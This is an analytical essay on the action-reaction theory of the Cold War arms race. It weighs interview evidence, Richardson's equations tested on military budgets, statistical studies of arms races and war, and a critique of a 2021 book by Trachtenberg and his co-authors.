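American analysts generally assumed that Soviet generals ordered the weapons they needed, as American generals were supposed to do, so they took the size of the Soviet arsenal as a sign of aggressive plans. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes the same habit of projecting American thinking onto Soviet leaders. A 1968 American intelligence estimate, quoted in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, avoided this mistake, calling Soviet military policy "in part a product of Kremlin politics."

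Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the interviews, was not entirely persuaded that industry had determined the numbers. Retired officers had an obvious motive for blaming the factories, although Hines reports that the industrialists also remembered usually getting their way. Faulty memory was also a problem. Vitalii Kataev, whose notebooks are a useful source on SDI, told Hines that the United States had been developing the MX missile in the mid-1960s, and said Hines was wrong when he objected that the program dated from the 1970s.

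The interviews also contain evidence that the Soviet Union built up its ICBM force partly in reaction to the United States. Burr and Savranskaya, citing General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff, note that Soviet leaders wanted more ICBMs because they thought the United States was trying to keep its lead. Nearly everyone Hines interviewed believed that the Americans were preparing to strike first. They had seen in satellite photographs that American silos stood close together with little protection, and concluded that such missiles made sense only for a first strike. In a 1972 exercise, briefers told Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when he had to push the button and asked whether this was really an exercise.

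The two explanations are compatible, because an industry that wants orders does better when its customers are frightened. Hines's period also begins in 1965, the year the new leadership decided to catch up with the United States, according to Gorton. The interviews better explain why production was so hard to stop than why the leadership made that decision.

### Who innovates first

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista reached a similar conclusion about technology by comparing American and Soviet development of tactical nuclear weapons. In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), he argued that American weapons usually began with scientists and middle-ranking officers, who had an idea, found allies in the services and Congress, and waited for an event abroad that would persuade the president. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central control discouraged junior people from promoting new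 ideas. Leaders tended to ignore such ideas until a foreign program drew their attention, and then they could mobilize resources very quickly.

If Evangelista is right, American weapons had domestic origins and their backers used the Soviet threat to sell them, whereas Soviet weapons were more often responses to American ones. The American hydrogen bomb fits this account, since Teller had promoted it for years before the Soviet atomic test gave him his chance. The Soviet atomic bomb also fits, since the Soviet authorities turned down Maslov and Shpinel's proposal in 1940 but spared no expense after Hiroshima.

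Other Soviet weapons fit this pattern less well. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM before the United States had a working one. The design bureau behind the Albatros glide vehicle lobbied for its project much as an American contractor would have, though by 1987 Soviet industry had far more power than it had under Stalin.

### Testing Richardson's equations on budgets

Statisticians have tried to measure reaction directly by fitting Richardson's equations to military spending. They take two countries' yearly budgets and look for the values of a, m and g that come closest to satisfying this equation for every year t:

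x(t) − x(t−1) = a·y(t−1) − m·x(t−1) + g

The left side is the change in the first state's budget since last year, and y(t−1) is what the rival spent last year. Suppose the best fit is a = 0.2, m = 0.3 and g = 10, and that last year the first state spent 80 and the rival 100. The predicted increase is 20 − 24 + 10, or 6. If the rival had spent 110, the predicted increase would be 8. If a is reliably above zero, researchers have evidence that the first state reacts to the rival's spending, but they need the same result for the rival before calling the competition a spiral.

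Studies of the United States and the Soviet Union have mostly found weak evidence that the two countries' military spending responded to each other's. In 1981, Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward found that domestic politics and economics explained the two countries' budgets better than the rival's spending did. In 1986, Charles Ostrom and Robin Marra found more reaction on the American side. They used the estimates of Soviet spending that American officials had at the time, while many earlier studies had used later and better figures. The officials' estimates are the right ones for this question because a government can only react to what it believes.

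Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith applied similar methods to two other pairs of rivals in 2003. They found that India and Pakistan did react to each other, and that their competition tended to stabilize rather than keep escalating. Even in this rivalry a third country matters, since India also arms against China, which defeated it in a border war in 1962.

They found little sign of a spiral between Greece and Turkey. Earlier studies of the pair disagreed. Christos Kollias and Stelios Makrydakis found in 1997 that each country reacted to the other, a year after George Georgiou and two co-authors had found no such reaction. Greece and Turkey have quarreled over Cyprus and the Aegean for decades, so it would be surprising if neither paid any attention to the other's forces. But other things could also have influenced their military decisions, since both belong to NATO and received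 American military aid, and Turkey was also fighting Kurdish insurgents. The studies have only a few decades of yearly figures to work with, so small changes in method can reverse the result.

Even perfect budget figures would be a poor measure of how a government reacts to one weapon. A cheap countermeasure, such as the Soviet program for attacking SDI's satellites, barely shows up in them. A government can also pay for a new missile by buying fewer tanks, without changing its total spending.

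Annual budgets can also mislead, because they record what a country buys in a year, while its rival worries about the country's whole arsenal. In 1969, Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute pointed out that the Soviets were spending $16 to $18 billion a year on strategic forces and the Americans $8 to $9 billion, with Soviet spending rising and American spending falling. He took this as evidence against the idea that each side was reacting to the other. But American spending fell because the United States had finished deploying its thousand Minuteman missiles two years earlier, and Soviet planners could still count those missiles in their silos.

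The Soviet figures were also imperfect. Moscow's published defense budget was widely disbelieved, so CIA analysts estimated what Soviet forces would have cost in dollars. Their estimate for 1983 was $235 billion, against $204 billion for the United States. They also judged that defense had taken a roughly constant share of the Soviet economy since 1965, about 14 percent by the early 1980s. A constant share suggests that Soviet spending followed the growth of the economy more than American budgets. In 1976, however, the CIA had roughly doubled its estimate of that share after deciding that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought. A statistician who fitted Richardson's equations before and after the revision would have used very different estimates of the Soviet defense burden.

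### Do arms races lead to war?

After the First World War, many politicians and ordinary people came to believe that competition in arms had made the war inevitable, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Race*. Senator William Borah warned that the naval rivalry among the United States, Britain and Japan was starting to resemble the one between Britain and Germany before 1914.

Samuel Huntington examined the historical record in a 1958 study, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* (1987). He thought war was more likely in a race's early years than after it had lasted a long time, and more likely when rivals competed in numbers than in quality. A race in numbers demands growing sacrifices from the public and can leave one side clearly behind, whereas in a race in quality, new technology keeps giving the side that is behind another chance.

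In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. The difference depends heavily on the two world wars, which Wallace split into many pairs of countries, counting each pair separately. In 1983 Paul Diehl merged overlapping disputes and used a stricter measure of arms races. In his data, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars were not preceded by a build-up of this kind. Susan Sample later found that build-ups went with a higher risk of war before 1945, but not in the nuclear age.

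Even a strong correlation would not prove that the arms caused the wars, because governments that expect a war prepare for it. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether an arms spiral makes both sides less safe. The nuclear cases, which matter most today, include no war between the superpowers.

### "When we build, they build"

The most thorough recent attack on the action-reaction theory is a 2021 book by Trachtenberg and his co-authors for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research center in Virginia. They used declassified documents and interviews with 14 former officials to examine eight turning points in American policy, from the decision to give up missile defenses around 1970 to the current replacement of aging nuclear weapons. They report "no empirical evidence" that rivals respond to American restraint with restraint of their own, and conclude that the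 United States has never been the main cause of an arms race.

Several interviewees cited Harold Brown's 1979 testimony, in which he said that Soviet spending had "shown no response to U.S. restraint" and then added, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Sources differ on his exact words and where he said them. The book cites a House hearing, while an earlier essay by Trachtenberg cites Senate testimony on February 21. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reports Brown as saying that the Soviets build up even "when we slow down," which is a weaker claim than building when the Americans cut.

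Brown's remark describes Soviet spending in the 1970s fairly well, and the CIA's estimate of a constant share supports it. It is much weaker evidence of how the Soviet Union would respond to American restraint. American budgets fell after the Vietnam War, but MIRVs were multiplying American warheads, and Podvig notes that the United States remained ahead in warheads and in the survivability of its forces during this period. Soviet planners had not seen the kind of cut Brown had in mind. Brown also made the remark as defense secretary, while explaining his budget to the committees that would vote on it.

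Trachtenberg and his co-authors are right that supporters of arms control made some bad predictions. Herbert Scoville, a former senior official, wrote in 1972 that once missile defenses were frozen, the Soviets would have "little excuse" to build more ICBM sites. They are also right that SDI did not set off the race in space its critics expected.

Their choice of evidence limits what they can prove. All 14 of the people they interviewed had served in the US government, some under Democratic presidents and more under Republican ones, and several had helped make the policies in question. John Rood had been Trachtenberg's superior at the Pentagon. The interviewees could explain from experience why the United States acted, but not why Moscow did. For Moscow's reasons, the study relies on other work, including the 1981 history and the 1995 interviews, both of which found that the two sides influenced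 each other.

The study also begins in the late 1960s, so it leaves out the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the American missile build-up, the cases with the strongest evidence of a Soviet reaction. In December 1962 McNamara privately advised Kennedy to estimate how many strategic weapons the country needed and then "take that requirement and double it and buy it," according to a transcript that Arms Control Wonk quotes. A study of American restraint that starts after those weapons were in place will find the Soviets building while the Americans were not.

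Some of the paper's own examples also assume that Moscow reacts to Washington. Richard Perle, a Reagan administration official, said in an interview for the paper that McNamara's ceiling of 1,000 Minutemen helped fuel the Soviet build-up, because Soviet planners could design a force to destroy a fixed number of silos. The paper also credits American missiles in Europe with bringing about the INF Treaty. If either claim is true, then Franklin Miller, another interviewee, was wrong to call it a "false premise" that the Russians react to the United States. Miller cited Russia's decision to keep MIRVs on its ICBMs after the United States took them off its own, but Russia gave up START II, which would have banned such missiles, only after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

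When Bush withdrew tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, Gorbachev responded in kind within eight days, even if he also had reasons of his own. The claim that no rival has ever returned American restraint is therefore too strong.

Another example in the paper comes from the British and German navies. Britain reduced its battleship program in 1906 and again in 1907, and Germany increased its program both times. Yet in 1906 Britain also completed HMS *Dreadnought*, whose speed and armament made every existing battleship obsolete. British politicians saw the reductions as a way to save money, but a German admiral had good reason to see a challenge. Similarly, the American ceiling on missiles in 1967 coincided with the development of MIRVs.

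Trachtenberg and his co-authors refute a narrower claim than the one many readers will take from their book. They say they do not deny that the two sides interacted, only that the United States led the interaction. At the book's launch, a speaker praised the strategist Colin Gray for calling his 1976 work *The Soviet-American Arms Race*, with the Soviets first, according to the proceedings published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021). If the United States was responding to Soviet programs, there was still action and reaction, and the dispute is about who started it.

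Costlow and his co-authors extend the argument to China. For half a century China kept a small nuclear force while the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. It began expanding rapidly only recently, when the American stockpile was already more than 80 percent smaller than it had been when the Berlin Wall fell. They think a decision by Xi Jinping explains the expansion far better than anything the United States did.

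The evidence Costlow and his co-authors present rules out the idea that China matches American numbers, but not that it is reacting to American missile defenses and accurate conventional weapons. Both have improved since 2002, and both threaten a small retaliatory force more than a large one. Costlow and his co-authors want the Pentagon to commission a sequel to the 1981 history, starting in 1973 and including China. Again, its writers would have access to American secrets but would have to guess what the other side's leaders told one another.
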